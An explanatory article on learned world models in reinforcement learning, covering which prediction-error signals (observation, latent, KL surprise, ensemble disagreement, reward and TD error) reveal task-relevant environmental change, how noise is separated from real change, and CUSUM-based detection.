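# Task-relevant and irrelevant prediction error in learned world models

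## What is a world model, and which prediction errors can an agent compute from it?

A world model is a learned model that predicts what an agent will observe, and often what reward it will receive, after it takes an action. Robots and game-playing programs use world models to compare plans before acting, or to practise on simulated experience, which is easier to collect than real experience. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, which learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft by practising on experience simulated by its world model. It was the first program to collect them without human demonstrations or a hand-made curriculum.

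The agent can also use these predictions to detect changes in its environment. After an action, it can compare the prediction with what happened, and a gap suggests that the environment is no longer the one the model learned. The size of the gap alone is a poor guide to how much the change matters. Switching on a lamp across the room alters nearly every pixel a camera records without affecting the robot's task, while a film of oil on the table can make every push go wrong even though it alters almost no pixels. However, an agent can compute several different errors from its model, and they respond to different kinds of change.

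### A robot and a block

Push-T is a simulated task in which a round pusher has to move a T-shaped block into a target position. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) describes it as a common robotics benchmark. This section uses it to introduce the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from reward.

The agent is the program that controls the pusher. Everything else (block, table, camera) belongs to the environment. At each time step the agent receives an observation, here a camera frame, and chooses an action, here a movement of the pusher. The environment returns a reward, a single number such as 1 when the block reaches the target and 0 otherwise. A policy is the rule that turns what the agent has observed so far into its next action. Earlier observations matter because one frame does not show how fast the block is moving or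 how slippery the table is.

Reward alone gives an agent little guidance when almost every push earns 0. Agents therefore estimate value, the discounted sum of future reward they can expect from a state under a given policy. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, which is between 0 and 1. If γ = 0.9 and a block is three pushes from the target, the reward of 1 comes with the third push, two steps later than the first, so the value is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The value is 0.9 from two pushes away and 1 from one push away. DreamerV3 uses γ = 0.997, so a reward 100 steps later still counts for about 74% of its full amount.

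### Inside a Dreamer-type model

DreamerV3 predicts a compressed version of each frame, called the latent state zₜ. The latent state is a list of variables that each take one of a fixed set of values, whose meanings are learned in training rather than assigned. The model's memory is a vector called the recurrent state, which the network updates from the previous recurrent state, latent state and action: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁). Before the new frame xₜ arrives, a latent predictor uses hₜ alone to produce a probability distribution over the latent state, p(zₜ | hₜ). Once the frame arrives, the encoder uses both hₜ and xₜ to produce a second distribution over the same latent state, q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ).

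Three output networks, or heads, each take both hₜ and zₜ as input. The image head reconstructs the camera frame, the reward head predicts the reward, and the continuation head predicts whether the episode continues.

Training penalises the errors of all three heads and the distance between the two latent distributions, so the prediction made without the frame moves towards the one made with it. Hafner and colleagues switch off the distance penalty once the distance falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), to stop the model from learning latent states that are easy to predict but contain almost no information. A well-trained model may therefore still register some surprise when nothing is wrong. Because the image head has to reconstruct the frame from the latent state, that state has to hold details such as the grain of the table, whether or not they matter for pushing blocks.

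Two more networks turn the model into an agent, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates the value of each state. Both learn from trajectories that the world model generates. These are sequences of latent states rather than images, with a prediction horizon of 16 steps.

### Designs that never redraw the frame

Joint-embedding predictive models have no image head. An encoder turns the current frame into a latent vector, zₜ = enc(xₜ), and a predictor estimates the next vector from zₜ and the action, ẑₜ₊₁ = pred(zₜ, aₜ). In LeWorldModel (Maes et al.), the prediction loss is the squared distance between ẑₜ₊₁ and the encoding of the actual next frame. Minimizing this loss alone can cause collapse, in which the encoder maps every frame to the same vector and the error falls to zero. LeWorldModel prevents collapse with a second loss term that pushes the encodings toward a Gaussian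 distribution, while DINO-WM avoids it by using a frozen, pretrained image encoder.

Neither model is trained with rewards. To act, LeWorldModel encodes a picture of the goal, predicts the results of many action sequences, and searches for one whose final latent vector is close to the goal's. The robot carries out the first few actions, then plans again from a new frame.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which predicts rewards but not frames, raw or encoded. One function turns past observations into a hidden state. A second takes that state and a candidate action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. A third predicts a value and a policy from any hidden state. Training unrolls the model for five steps and penalises only errors in reward, value and policy. The hidden state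 need not contain enough information to reconstruct the frame, so it can leave out the grain of the table. Researchers call such models value-equivalent, since planning in them should give the same values as planning in the real environment.

### The error signals

What an agent can compute depends on which of these parts it has.

| Signal | What the agent compares | When it exists | What it requires |
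|---|---|---|---|
| Observation error | predicted frame with actual frame | after the outcome | an image head |
| Latent error | predicted latent state with the encoding of the actual frame | after the outcome | an encoder and a latent predictor |
| KL surprise | distribution over latent states after the frame with the distribution before it | after the outcome | a model that outputs distributions |
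| Ensemble disagreement | predictions of several separately trained models with one another | before the outcome | several trained predictors |
| Reward prediction error | reward received with reward predicted for that step | after the outcome | a reward head |
| Temporal-difference (TD) error | reward plus discounted value of the new state with the value of the old state | after the outcome | a value function |

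Suppose someone has oiled the table. The block starts three pushes from the target. The robot gives it the usual push, and the block slides past the target and stops five pushes away.

Observation error is the simplest to compute. The agent subtracts the predicted frame from the camera's frame, pixel by pixel, and averages the absolute differences. It computes latent error the same way, but with encodings instead of frames. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) gives latent error a general form, S = d(p(f_C(x), a), f_T(x)), where f_C encodes the context the model starts from, f_T encodes the target it has to predict, p is the predictor, a is the action and d is a distance measure. Observation error is in units of brightness, but the units of latent error depend on what each network learns in training, which is why Hristov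 and colleagues compare the size of latent errors only within a single model.

KL surprise is named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) writes it for DreamerV3 as KL[q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ)], where p gives the probability of each latent state zₜ before the model sees frame xₜ, and q gives it afterward. The surprise is the sum of q log(q/p) over all possible latent states. For example, if a latent state had only two values, "block stopped" and "block slid on", the model might give them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 before the frame. If the frame shows a stopped block and the probabilities become 0.95 and 0.05, the surprise is about 0.02 nats. If it shows the block far past the target and they become 0.05 and 0.95, the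 surprise is about 2 nats. LeWorldModel and DINO-WM predict a single vector without probabilities, so KL surprise can't be computed from their predictions.

Ensemble disagreement can be computed without observing an outcome. In *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026), Khan and Šiljak trained three predictors for DINO-WM with the same architecture on resampled data, and used the spread of their predictions as the signal. The predictors should agree where training data was plentiful and differ where it was thin, so the spread should measure model uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that more data could remove. A planner can therefore use this signal to decide whether to trust an imagined sequence of pushes before making any of them, when none of the other signals in the table is available.

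The two reward-based signals differ on the oiled table. The model predicted a reward of 0 for the first push and the robot received 0, so the reward prediction error is zero. The TD error is r + γV(s′) − V(s), where V(s) is the value of the old state and V(s′) that of the new one. On a normal table the block would have stopped two pushes from the target, giving a TD error of 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0. On the oiled table it is five pushes away, where the value is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, so the TD error is 0.9 × 0.66 − 0.81, or about −0.22. The reward prediction error would stay at zero until a push that should have moved the block to the target failed to do so. Computing the TD error requires a value function, which DreamerV3's critic provides, but no world model.

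LeWorldModel has neither a reward head nor a critic, so an agent using it can compute only latent error and, if extra predictors are trained, disagreement. With MuZero, an agent can compute the two reward-based errors. It could also subtract the hidden state MuZero predicted from the one it computes after the next frame, but no term in the training loss trains the two to match, so a large difference might mean little.

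### Changes that matter and changes that do not

A cosmetic change alters appearance without changing the best policy or its return (the discounted reward it collects). In the block-pushing task, brighter lighting and shifted scene colours are both examples. Hristov and colleagues, for instance, recolour Push-T frames without changing the simulator's physical state. A change can be cosmetic even if it makes a particular robot perform worse. New lighting might cause encoder errors that make the robot push badly, but the task still requires the same pushes.

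A consequential change is a change in dynamics or reward that lowers the return of the current policy or alters the best policy. Khan and Šiljak test two changes that may qualify. In the first, the floor becomes slippery and the block keeps sliding after the pusher stops. In the second, there is friction between the pusher and the block, which was absent from the training data. At the highest friction setting, the pusher grips the block and carries it along without turning it. Khan and Šiljak measured errors in the block's predicted position, not lost reward, so that these changes are consequential is inferred from the task. A policy that relies on the block stopping or turning needs different pushes after the change.

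The clause about altering the best policy covers changes that do not make the agent's current policy perform worse. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, tested agents in a grid maze where deadly lava suddenly became safe to cross. The old route still worked, but the change opened a shortcut that an agent built on DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, never found. An agent that always walks around the lava makes no wrong predictions about it, so none of the after-the-fact signals can detect the change.

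### Scoring a detector

A detector can use any of these signals, raising an alarm whenever the signal crosses a set threshold. The false alarm rate is how often the detector raises an alarm when nothing has changed. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, measure it by running the detector in the original training environment. Even a detector with a low false alarm rate can be unusable. If a robot takes ten steps a second and each step has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the robot stops every ten seconds on average. Khan and Šiljak calculate the rate over whole runs of the task, and Hristov and colleagues calculate it over video clips, so their rates are not directly comparable.

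Detection delay is the number of steps between the change and the alarm. Zollicoffer and colleagues count from the first step where the change is observable, because oil at the far end of the table has no visible effect until the block reaches it. Delay means little without the false alarm rate, since a detector that fires at every step has no delay. Lowering the threshold shortens the delay but raises the false alarm rate.

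The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC, lets us compare detectors without choosing a threshold. The ROC curve plots the share of real changes a detector catches against its false alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen moment after a change scores higher than a randomly chosen moment without one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the detector does no better than chance. Below 0.5, the signal tends to fall when the world changes. A high AUC does not guarantee a good alarm, because someone still has to choose the threshold, usually without examples of the change to come.

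All three measures also depend on what the tester counts as a change. Zollicoffer and colleagues look for novelties, which they define as sudden, lasting changes in the observations or the dynamics. Their tests on the Atari game Freeway include one version with recoloured cars and another with frozen cars, and they score detection of either change equally.

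## Why does the size of a pixel error say so little about whether a change matters?

A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels holds 12,288 values, one for each pixel in each of three colour channels. Suppose each value runs from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). If the scene brightens slightly and every value rises by 0.05, a model that predicted the old brightness has a mean squared error of 0.05², or 0.0025. Suppose instead that the brightness stays the same, but the model predicts a white ball, 2 by 2 pixels on a black background, in the wrong place. If the predicted and actual positions don't overlap, eight pixels are wrong. That makes 24 values, each wrong by 1, and a mean squared error of 24/12,288, or about 0.0020. The brightness change produces the larger error, even though points in the video game Pong depend on the ball's position and not on the screen's brightness. The gap is wider with mean absolute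 error, which is 0.05 for the brightness change and about 0.002 for the ball.

Each value adds the square of its error to the total, so a change counts in proportion to its area and the square of its contrast. A grey ball that differs from the background by 0.2 adds 1/25 as much as a white one. Nothing in the formula depends on what the change does to the player. Once the predicted and actual balls no longer overlap, a miss of three pixels adds as much as a miss of forty. Leaving the ball out of the prediction adds only half as much as putting it in the wrong place, because only 12 values are then wrong. A model that can't reliably predict where the ball will go can therefore lower its expected loss by drawing a faint ball, or none.

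In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran five world models, including DreamerV3, as stand-alone simulators of Pong. Balls vanished, changed direction for no reason or bounced wrongly off the paddle. To fix this, they added a loss term equal to the squared error inside the ball's outline divided by the ball's area. For a missing 2 by 2 pixel ball, this term equals 1, about a thousand times what the same mistake adds to the whole-image error. They then trained new players entirely inside each model and tested them in the real game, where scores run from −21 to 21. The extra term raised the average score by 6 to 12 points for four of the five models and made no difference for the fifth. The best average was still only −1, and the gains may be exaggerated because Lu and colleagues used the same kind of score to choose the strength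 of the term for each model. The method also requires a person to specify in advance that the ball matters.

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) noticed this problem in *World Models*, at the start of the current line of research. Their image model reproduced the brick pattern on the walls of a shooting game, which was useless to the player, but failed to reproduce the road tiles in a racing game, which the driver needed.

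Pixel error is still informative at the extremes. *WorldGym* (2025), which tests robot policies inside a video-generating world model, reports that every generated video with a mean squared error below 0.02 looked like a good simulation to human judges. But if pixel values there also run from 0 to 1, the error from the misplaced ball would be only a tenth of that threshold. Among models that are all fairly accurate, lower pixel error can accompany a less successful policy. In *DC-WAM* (2026), the predicted frames of the most successful robot policy had a worse peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic rescaling of mean squared error, than those of several less successful variants.

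### The same total error in different places

These comparisons leave open whether the location of the errors causes the difference, because the models differ in other ways too. In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) held the total error fixed and varied where it occurred. The world in their study does not change during a run, and the errors are in the model. An agent whose world has changed since training is in much the same position, because its model is now wrong about some things and right about others. The question is whether its plans depend on the things it has wrong.

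The world is a grid of 8 by 8 cells, divided by a wall with one door. The agent has to pick up a key, open the door and reach a goal on the other side within 60 steps. The best policy takes 11 to 13 steps. The agent receives 12 numbers instead of an image. Six of them matter: the agent's two coordinates, the key's two coordinates, a flag for carrying the key and a flag for the door being open. The other six are distractors: a colour bit that stays fixed for the episode, a bit that flips at every step, and the coordinates of two objects that move at random and affect nothing.

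Because the six relevant numbers have only 16,384 possible combinations, Wang and colleagues could calculate V*, the value of each state under the best policy, exactly. They then measured the relevance of each number by changing it alone and recording how much the value moved:

wⱼ = E |V*(s⊕ⱼ) − V*(s)|

Here s⊕ⱼ is the state s with only the j-th number changed, and E is an average over 3,000 sampled states. The nonzero weights, scaled to add up to 1, range from 0.29 for the agent's horizontal position to 0.10 for the door flag. Every distractor has a weight of 0.

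Decision-relevant prediction error uses these weights to average the model's squared errors over a simulated run of H steps:

DRPE = E [ (1/H) Σₜ Σⱼ wⱼ (ŝₜⱼ − sₜⱼ)² ]

The true value of the j-th number after t steps is sₜⱼ, and ŝₜⱼ is the model's prediction from the same start and actions. Wang and colleagues used H = 10. The formula equals the total error when all 12 numbers have the same weight, so the two measures differ only in their weights.

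To control where the errors fell, Wang and colleagues built most of their models from the true rules of the gridworld instead of training them. They added random noise after every simulated step, with separate noise levels for the relevant numbers and the distractors. Combining eight levels for the relevant numbers with six for the distractors gave 48 models. With each model, the same planner simulated all 256 sequences of four moves, scored the resulting states by looking up V*, took the first move of the best sequence, and planned again.

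Two of these models had nearly the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152. The one with noise only on the distractors reached the goal in 97% of episodes, the same rate as a model with no added noise. The other, with most of its error on the relevant numbers, reached it in 37%. When Wang and colleagues raised the distractor noise until the total error was 1.864, twelve times as large, the success rate stayed at 97%.

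Rank correlations run from −1 (the model with the larger error always succeeds less often) through 0 (no relation) to 1. Across all 55 models (48 noisy and seven trained), success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with relevant error. Across the 48 noisy models alone, the correlations were −0.32 and −0.98.

The correlation of −0.98 shows that success fell as the noise rose, but not that the weights are right. The planner never uses the distractors, and each noisy model has a single noise level for everything relevant, so its relevant error and success rate both depend on that level alone. The weights hardly mattered. Weighting the six relevant numbers equally worked just as well, and so did scoring only the carrying flag. Including something irrelevant did far more harm. When Wang and colleagues added the fixed colour bit to the six, the correlation weakened from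 −0.98 to −0.45. Relevance also depends on the task rather than the world, since the same bit became relevant once they gave the agent a second task that depended on it.

### Why equal errors can have unequal effects

Three propositions in the paper explain the pattern. Under Proposition 1, if two models make the same predictions about the relevant numbers for every state and action the planner evaluates, they lead to the same behaviour and return, however wrong either is about the distractors. The planner scores an action by the predicted reward plus the discounted V* of the predicted state, and neither depends on the distractors. Both models therefore give each action the same score, so the planner chooses the same first move and reaches the same next state, where the argument repeats.

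Two models can have almost the same total error and very different returns (Proposition 2). In the proof, one model has noise only on the distractors, which leaves the agent's behaviour optimal by Proposition 1. The other has noise on the relevant numbers, strong enough that the planner's choices hardly depend on the real state, so its return is no better than that of the best fixed sequence of moves. Total error grows smoothly with either kind of noise, so the first model's distractor noise can be raised until the totals match. The difference in return can be made arbitrarily close to the gap between the best policy and the best fixed sequence.

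Together, the two results show that an agent can't reliably use total error to detect changes that matter. A threshold low enough to catch the harmful change will also catch harmless changes of the same size or larger.

According to Proposition 3, even errors in relevant numbers can be harmless. The planner rounds predicted coordinates to whole cells before looking up their value, so predicting 3.3 when the true position is 3 changes nothing. Success stayed at 97% while the noise was at most 0.1 cells per step, then fell to 85% at 0.2 and 37% at 0.35. The fall starts well below half a cell because the noise accumulates. After four simulated steps, noise of 0.1 per step has a standard deviation of 0.2 cells and puts a coordinate in the wrong cell about 1% of the time. At 0.35 per step, the standard deviation is 0.7 cells and the coordinate is wrong nearly half the time. How much error an agent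 can tolerate therefore depends on how finely its planner distinguishes states and how far ahead it looks.

All of this assumes that the planner ignores irrelevant features. Wang and colleagues point out that a value network that takes pixels as input may have learned features that merely correlate with irrelevant ones, in which case Proposition 1 holds only approximately.

### Where relevant error fails too

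Relevant error worked in this experiment partly because Wang and colleagues had built the world and knew what mattered in it. They also tried to estimate the weights without that knowledge, as anyone with a real robot would have to. They used a learned model of the gridworld to train a network to approximate the value function, then measured how much its output changed when they varied each number. The estimated weights put about 40% of the total on distractors and had a correlation of 0.09 with the true weights of the six relevant numbers. Relevant error computed from these weights had a rank correlation of −0.24 with success, no better than total error.

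The seven trained models are a harder test, because nobody chose where their errors would fall. Wang and colleagues varied the amount of data and how heavily the training loss weighted different numbers.

| Emphasis in the training loss | Training steps recorded | Success | Total error | Relevant error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All numbers equal | 20,000 | 75% | 0.145 | 0.076 |
| More on key pickups and door openings | 20,000 | 79% | 0.128 | 0.043 |
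| Less on relevant numbers | 20,000 | 40% | 0.168 | 0.105 |
| More on relevant numbers | 20,000 | 35% | 0.111 | 0.020 |
| Relevant numbers only | 20,000 | 4% | 0.102 | 0.011 |
| All numbers equal | 12,000 | 70% | 0.355 | 0.383 |
| All numbers equal | 4,000 | 47% | 0.187 | 0.125 |

Total error and relevant error rank these seven models in the same order. Both have a rank correlation of +0.43 with success, so the models with larger errors tended to do better, though seven models are too few to establish a pattern. The model with the lowest relevant error succeeded 4% of the time. Wang and colleagues trained it to predict only the relevant numbers, and they attribute its failure to drift. Each prediction becomes the input for the next one, so the untrained guesses about the distractors soon carry the simulation into states unlike any in the training data. Its low relevant error was also an average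 over actions like those in the data, while the planner tries every sequence of moves.

An average can also hide a large error on a rare event. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues trained a model on 12,000 steps of random movement, in which the agent rarely picked up the key. The model's average error on the carrying flag was 0.070, slightly lower than the 0.080 of a model trained on better data. But at the moment of pickup, when the flag should go to 1, it predicted 0.19. The door opens in the simulation only if the flag is above 0.5, so every simulated route to the goal ended at a closed door. The agent wandered around the first room and never reached the goal. If pickups make up one step in a thousand, a squared error of 0.67 at each adds less than 0.001 to the average.

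Liu and Tang (2026), in *Events, Not Pixels*, looked for the same effect in world models that predict 64 by 64 frames of Atari games. They had each model simulate 60 steps, used a separate detector to read rewards and game endings off the simulated frames, and compared the resulting return with the real one. Then they replaced a few of the simulated frames with real ones to see which replacements brought the return closest to the real one. Replacing the frames around real rewards and endings removed 70% of the error in the return in the median case, although the pixel error in those frames was about the same as in the others. Replacing the same number of frames where the pixel error was largest removed 15%, slightly less than the 17% from replacing frames at random.

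Repairing reward events is bound to help to some extent, because the return is a sum of rewards. But the model could also have gone wrong by predicting rewards at other times, when there were none, and one model did appear to do this in the game Boxing. The largest pixel errors did not show where the return went wrong, which is the more useful finding for an agent that monitors its own predictions. Liu and Tang studied unchanged games, so their result concerns what the models had failed to learn. A change that affects only these rare reward events would presumably be just as hard to find by pixel error.

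### Models that plan in latent space

Models that plan with latent states show a similar gap between prediction error and task success, even though their encoders could discard pixels that don't matter. The reason for the gap is not always the same as in models that predict pixels.

You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, start from what a planner does with its predictions. For each candidate plan u, it predicts a cost D̂(u), here the distance between the final latent state and the goal, and it carries out the plan û with the lowest predicted cost. If D(u) is the true cost and u* the plan that is truly best, then

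D(û) − D(u*) ≤ 2 · maxᵤ |D̂(u) − D(u)|

Suppose the predicted score of every plan is within 1 unit of its true score. The chosen plan may then look 1 unit better than it is and the best plan 1 unit worse, so the agent loses at most 2 units by following the chosen plan. This bound depends on the worst error among all the plans the planner considers. Validation loss, the usual measure of a trained model, is an average over recorded data, and many candidate plans lead to states that aren't in the recordings. A model can be perfect on every recorded state and still wrongly predict that an unrecorded shove will put the block exactly on its target. You et al. call such a plan a hole. The planner tends to choose holes because it picks the plan with the best predicted score, whereas a bad plan that looks even worse than it is does no harm.

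To test this, they trained image-based models much like LeWorldModel on Push-T and on TwoRoom, a task where a point must travel between two rooms through a door. Three Push-T models that differed only in their random seed had validation losses within about 8% of one another, but succeeded in 78%, 84% and 92% of trials. Across all runs, the rank correlation between validation loss and success was 0.024, practically zero. A measure of accuracy on the states that the planner's own candidates reach had a correlation of 0.62 with success. Within one training run, the version with the lowest loss succeeded 90% of the time, while the version saved one epoch (one pass through the training data) earlier succeeded 98% of the time.

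The evidence is limited in places. Each condition had only three seeds, and You and colleagues say that one weak seed accounts for part of the difference between their training methods on Push-T. The three losses were also too close together to have predicted much, and the result doesn't show that a model with ten times the loss would plan equally well. Choosing models by the better accuracy measure brought no improvement over choosing them by success.

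Their explanation also applies less directly to an agent that checks its predictions while it works. If such an agent falls into a hole, it carries out the bad plan and sees the outcome, so the error shows up, although too late for that plan. The agent never observes the outcomes of the plans it rejected.

Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, examined those rejected plans by resetting a simulator to the same state and running 300 action sequences from it. They then split the latent error exactly into an error common to all 300 predictions and errors in how the predictions differ from one another. A planner has to choose between actions, so the differences should matter most to it. Across four kinds of model and four tasks, the common part was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations. But in six of those 14, correcting only the differences improved the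 ranking of the plans more than correcting only the common part, even though it left more error. The other combinations gave no such clear result, and in a separate test with LeWorldModel, correcting the common part worked better on two tasks. Training models to predict the differences better produced no confirmed gain in success when the planner was run. Hu and Xu (2026), in *VPFlow*, found that adding a loss for accurate latent prediction made their planner succeed less often.

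A lower error can also fail to help because of how the planner uses the prediction. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) compared three versions of LeWorldModel on TwoRoom. For goals 25 frames away, success rose with accuracy, from 78% for the least accurate version to 84% and then 94% for the most accurate. For goals 100 frames away, with 150 steps to reach them, the least accurate version succeeded 80% of the time, the middle one 14% and the most accurate 26%.

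A follow-up, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026), traced the reversal to the latent distance to the goal, which the planner minimises. In the most accurate version, this distance stopped growing once the point was about 80 units from the goal, in an arena about 192 units across. Beyond about 120 units it began to shrink, so moving away from the goal could reduce the distance the planner was minimising. Singh replaced it with a learned estimate of how many steps separate two frames, without changing the model. Success on the distant goals rose from 26% to 98%, and the most accurate model became the best at long-distance planning too. The result comes from one simple task with one training seed per model, but in that task the planner already had accurate predictions and could not use them with the original distance measure.

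## How can error from unavoidable randomness be told apart from error caused by a change?

Suppose a television in the robot's room shows static, and each pixel takes a new value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 in every frame. The best prediction for each pixel is 0.5, which has a mean squared error of 1/12, or about 0.083, and more training can't reduce it. If the screen fills a tenth of the camera's view, it adds about 0.008 to the error of the whole frame, four times as much as the misplaced ball in Pong. A detector sensitive enough to flag the ball would therefore raise an alarm at every step, even though the distribution of the static hasn't changed.

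Curiosity researchers call this the noisy-television problem. They encourage agents to explore by rewarding them for their own prediction errors. Such an agent can stop exploring and watch a television showing static, because static is unpredictable and keeps producing errors.

*Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) measures error as surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to what happened. For an ideal predictor, expected surprisal is the sum of the information that the observation gives about how the environment works and the randomness that would remain even with a perfect model of the environment. Only the first term shrinks as the predictor learns. For example, a model that already assigns the correct probabilities to a fair coin still has a surprisal of 0.69 nats at every toss, but has nothing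 more to learn from the tosses.

### Dividing an error by its expected size

A model can learn how large its errors usually are. For each value y that it has to predict, it outputs a mean μ and a variance σ², and training minimises the Gaussian negative log-likelihood:

L = ½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability density that a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ² gives to y, with a constant omitted. An error adds less to the second term where the predicted variance is large. The first term grows with the variance, so predicting a large variance everywhere doesn't minimise the loss. The derivative with respect to σ² is (σ² − (y − μ)²) / (2σ⁴), which averages zero when σ² equals the average squared error. The predicted variance therefore settles at about 1/12 for the static and close to zero for a wall that always looks the same.

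The agent can then compute a standardised residual, z = (y − μ)/σ, which expresses each error as a multiple of its expected size. Suppose the model's prediction for a noisy screen is wrong by 5 units, with a predicted standard deviation of 5, and its prediction for a door's position is wrong by 0.5, with a predicted standard deviation of 0.1. The screen has ten times the raw error, but its z is 1 and the door's is 5. If errors follow a normal distribution, the absolute value of z is at least 1 about a third of the time and at least 5 less than once in a million times. Some theories of the brain include a similar operation, called precision weighting.

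In an ordinary camera frame of 12,288 values, about 33 will have a z beyond 3 by chance, so one such value isn't enough to indicate a change. A detector can instead add up the squares of all the z values and compare the total with its usual level.

### Subtracting the noise

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, used the predicted variance to keep curious agents away from the television. They subtracted it from the squared error instead of dividing by it, so the reward for each predicted value was (y − μ)² − ησ², where η is a weight chosen by hand. With η = 1, the reward is 25 − 25 = 0 for the screen in the example and 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24 for the door.

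Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested the variance method by giving agents an action that made the next observation unpredictable. In MiniGrid, a set of small mazes, the action filled about half of the observation with random values. Agents rewarded for raw error visited far fewer states once this action was available, while agents that subtracted the variance were almost unaffected. In the video games Mario and Space Invaders, the action replaced the next frame with an unrelated photograph. The variance method did better there than all three of the other curiosity methods tested, although two of them did better than it when the action was unavailable.

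In the Atari game Bank Heist, banks reappear in random places each time the player's car leaves a maze and returns, and it is hard to predict when dropped dynamite will explode. A curious agent without the variance correction kept leaving and returning while dropping dynamite. It also scored well, because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car. With the correction, the agent explored more of the maze but scored fewer points, because discounting noise led it away from unpredictable events that had earned it points.

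*Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) describes a more recent variant, with a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the noise. The penalty disappears if the agent can soon reach something it could learn from, so a noisy corridor doesn't have to stop the agent from reaching a new room.

### Rewarding a fall in error

An agent can also recognise static because its prediction error there doesn't fall with practice. Methods based on learning progress reward the agent for improving its model rather than for error. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, train a second network to predict how large the model's error was before its latest update. The reward is the natural logarithm of this predicted error minus that of the current error. Halving an error gives a reward of 0.69 whether the error was large or small, and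 static that remains as unpredictable as before gives about zero.

One experiment compared the learning-progress method with the variance method on pairs of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 was always followed by the same image, and an image of a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. The learning-progress reward fell to about zero for both kinds of pair after roughly 150 training steps. The variance method needed about 400 steps, and until then it gave the two kinds different rewards. In a driving task called MountainCar, adding a source of random observations reduced the share of the state space that the learning-progress agent visited from 76.5% to 67.0%. The variance method's share fell from 33.0% to 13.2%. Without the noise, four of the other methods visited more of the state space than learning progress.

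How an agent measures progress makes a large difference. In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) built a 30 by 30 grid in which every cell displays 200 black or white pixels. Each cell in the left half always displays the same pattern, while each cell in the right half displays a new random pattern at every visit. The best prediction for a random pixel is 0.5, so the smallest possible error for a random cell is √(200 × 0.5²), or about 7.07. After 35,000 steps of exploration, Bhaskara and Wang measured the model's error on only the predictable cells.

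| What the agent earned a reward for | Final error on predictable cells |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random movement) | 2.348 |
| Raw prediction error | 7.114 |
| Fall in error after one training update | 2.939 |
| Error above a learned estimate of the noise | 1.858 |
| Error above the true noise level | 1.736 |

Agents rewarded for raw error spent almost all their time among the random cells. Their final error was about the same as guessing 0.5 for every pixel, so they had learned essentially nothing about the predictable half. Rewarding the drop in error after a single update worked less well than moving at random, which Bhaskara and Wang attribute to the noise in a one-sample measurement. Their own method trains a critic, a network that estimates how much error will remain at each cell once the model has finished learning. Estimating this remaining error is easier than predicting what a cell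 will display, and by step 400 the critic's estimate for the random cells was within 5% of the true value, long before the model itself was accurate.

Elmoznino and colleagues found the same pattern in three other tasks, including the code-breaking game Mastermind. When they added noise, agents trained to seek surprisal did worse than agents that chose at random, while two learning-progress rewards still worked. In these tasks, the result of a trial does not depend on the state left by the previous trial. Elmoznino and colleagues also proved that when results do depend on that state, no reward computed from finitely many of the predictor's probabilities matches the true information gain in every environment.

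All these experiments keep the rules of the environment fixed, so they show how to ignore noise but not how to detect a change. If a familiar door suddenly behaved differently, Hou and colleagues' reward would at first turn negative, because the error would be larger than expected. It would become positive only once the model began to learn the new behaviour. Bhaskara and Wang's reward would rise immediately and stay high until the model or the critic adapted, so it is the more natural choice for detecting changes. Ensemble disagreement is another way to separate ignorance from noise, since models trained on enough static should all predict the same average.

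### Adding up small errors into an alarm

A threshold on single residuals catches the door with a z of 5, but can miss a change that makes every error slightly larger. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up the evidence over time:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + dₜ − k)

The score dₜ measures how much larger than usual the error is at step t, in standard deviations. It must average zero when nothing has changed. For normally distributed errors, the squared standardized error z² has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1.41, so a suitable score is (z² − 1)/1.41. At each step, the test adds dₜ minus a small allowance k to a running total S, and it raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h.

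With an allowance of k = 0.5 and an alarm threshold of h = 8, the screen's z² averages 1, so its score averages zero and the allowance keeps pulling the total back down. A door error with a z of 5 scores 17 and sets off the alarm at once. If the door's hinge stiffens and its errors become 1.5 times their usual size, few of them stand out, but z² now averages 2.25 and the score averages 0.88. After subtracting the allowance, the total grows by about 0.38 per step and passes 8 after about 21 steps.

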